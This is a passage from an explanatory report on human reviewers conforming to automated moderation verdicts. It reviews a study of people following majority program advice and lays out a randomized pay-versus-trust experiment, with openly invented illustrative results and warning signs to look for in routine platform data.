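The table shows how often people who were right at first switched to the wrong answer when most or all of the advice was wrong.

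| Prediction | One program | Three programs, one dissenting | Three programs, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 51% | 40% | 79% |
| reoffending | 27% | 25% | 58% |
| dating | 44% | 35% | 68% |

Some of this switching was reasonable. If three programs were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their unanimous answer would be right about 88% of the time when it contradicted someone who is right 64% of the time, so a person who wanted to be accurate should switch. But the trees had learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some errors, which made their agreement weaker evidence than this. The cases on which all three agreed may also have differed from the others in ways that made people more willing to switch.

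Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people were partly counting votes and partly yielding to social pressure. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, although average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the programs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change how often people followed them. Final answers were more accurate with three programs than with one on the income and dating tasks, but five programs brought no significant gain over one on any task.

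A platform that shows reviewers several programs' verdicts should therefore expect those verdicts to influence reviewers more when the programs all agree. Reviewers who copy a unanimous verdict may not be thinking about money.

### A test that separates payment from trust

None of these experiments made the comparison a requester needs, between people paid for matching a program and people paid a flat amount. A requester can do this by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups. Two groups see the program's verdict before answering, and two never see it. In each pair, one group receives flat pay and the other receives a bonus for every answer that matches the verdict.

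In the running example, the test could work as follows:

1. The platform collects ordinary posts that experts have already judged and whose fate is settled, so that the test can't affect any user.
2. It gives a randomly chosen tenth of the posts the wrong verdict and the rest the right one. The verdicts are the same for all four groups.
3. It tells every reviewer that the program is right about 90% of the time.
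4. It asks each reviewer what she saw in the post herself.
5. It pays 10 cents per match in the bonus groups and 7.4 cents per post in the others. An honest reviewer who can't see the verdict then earns the same amount on average either way.
6. It counts how often each group matches the wrong verdicts.

A reviewer who reports her private signal is wrong 20% of the time, so she matches 20% of the wrong verdicts. Any excess over 20% measures how far the verdict influences her reports. Choosing the planted errors at random makes this comparison reliable, because the arbiter's natural errors may fall on difficult posts, where an honest reviewer would also be wrong more often.

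The question must also ask what she saw, because an honest best guess on an ordinary post would match every wrong verdict.

The results below are invented. They are based on the assumption that reviewers who see the verdict adopt it on 15% of posts under flat pay and 40% with the bonus, and otherwise report what they saw in the post.

| Group | Matches wrong verdicts | Matches right verdicts | Reviewers' own accuracy | Wrong verdicts contradicted per 1,000 posts |
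|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden, flat pay | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| hidden, bonus | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| shown, flat pay | 32% | 83% | 81.5% | 68 |
| shown, bonus | 52% | 88% | 84% | 48 |

Seeing the verdict adds 12 points under flat pay. Reviewers in that group don't earn more by matching the verdict, so the platform can attribute those points to trust in the program or to reviewers copying it to save effort. The bonus adds another 20 points when reviewers can see the verdict. Dropping the bonus but still showing the verdict should remove the 20 points and leave the 12. The platform would have to hide the verdict to remove both.

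Reviewers become more accurate as they copy the program's verdicts more often, because the program judges ordinary posts better than they do. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the group that contradicts the fewest of the program's wrong verdicts.

In this table, the bonus looks harmless when the verdict is hidden, but only because reviewers can't predict errors planted at random. They may be able to predict real errors, so the platform should include posts from any of the arbiter's known blind spots, with its actual verdicts. On 1,000 such posts, a reviewer who always answered "fine" would match 300 of the arbiter's 325 errors, or 92%. If reviewers who can't see the verdict match far more than 20% of these errors when paid a bonus, but not when paid a flat rate, the payment is the cause.

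The number of reviewers limits the test's precision more than the number of posts does, because some people copy the verdict much more than others. If each reviewer sees 20 wrong verdicts and a fifth of the variation in matching comes from lasting differences between reviewers, the platform needs about 50 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in matching from 20% to 32%. It needs about twice as many per group to detect a 12-point difference between the bonus's effect when the verdict is shown and its effect when the verdict is hidden.

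The platform should recruit everyone before they learn how they will be paid, so that the groups don't attract different people, as the batches in the counting experiment may have done. It should also tell the flat-pay groups that nobody will judge them by their matches. Otherwise they may conform to protect their standing, and the comparison will understate the bonus's effect.

The same design can test a better payment that the platform is thinking of adopting, such as correlated agreement conditioned on the verdict. The platform can add two groups who receive that payment, one that sees the verdict and one that doesn't. It can also give some people in each group a short explanation and the rest a full one. The test should last long enough for reviewers to receive several pay statements, since the students who saw the numbers only as feedback became less truthful over time.

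### Warning signs in routine data

Most platforms can't run an experiment every month, but they have records of verdicts, answers, times and payments. Several patterns in these records can suggest that reviewers are conforming. Each pattern also has an innocent explanation, so a platform should check before it accuses anyone.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with the arbiter more every month | The arbiter has improved, or the posts have become easier | Measure agreement only on posts where experts found the verdict wrong |
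| Labels on one type of post change soon after an update to the arbiter | The written rules changed at the same time, as baseball's strike zone did | Compare reviewers who can't see the new verdicts |
| Reviewers are wrong more often when the arbiter is wrong | The same posts are hard for both | Hide the verdict on a random sample of posts |
| Overrides fall after reviewers receive their first pay statement | New reviewers are learning the rules | See whether correct overrides fall as well as wrong ones |
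| Many reviewers' agreement rates are just above the level needed for a bonus | Reviewers below that level have left | Follow the same reviewers over time |
| Reviewers skip topics on which they used to disagree with the arbiter, as some Community Notes raters may have done | Those posts are distressing, or interest in the topic has faded | Assign posts at random |
| Reviewers answer faster | They have gained experience | Ask them to mark the words that break the rule |

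The third sign can be large. In the running example, honest reviewers are wrong on 20% of posts whether the verdict is right or wrong. Reviewers who adopt the verdict on 40% of ordinary posts are wrong on 52% of the posts with a wrong verdict and 12% of those with a right one. But a batch of sarcastic posts could produce a similar gap without any copying.

A platform can rule out that explanation by permanently hiding the verdict on a small random share of posts, so that hard posts are as common in the hidden sample as elsewhere. In the invented results above, reviewers with a bonus match 84% of the verdicts they can see and 74% of those they can't. A lasting gap like this shows that seeing the verdict changes their answers, but the platform still needs the flat-pay groups to find out how much of the change the bonus causes.
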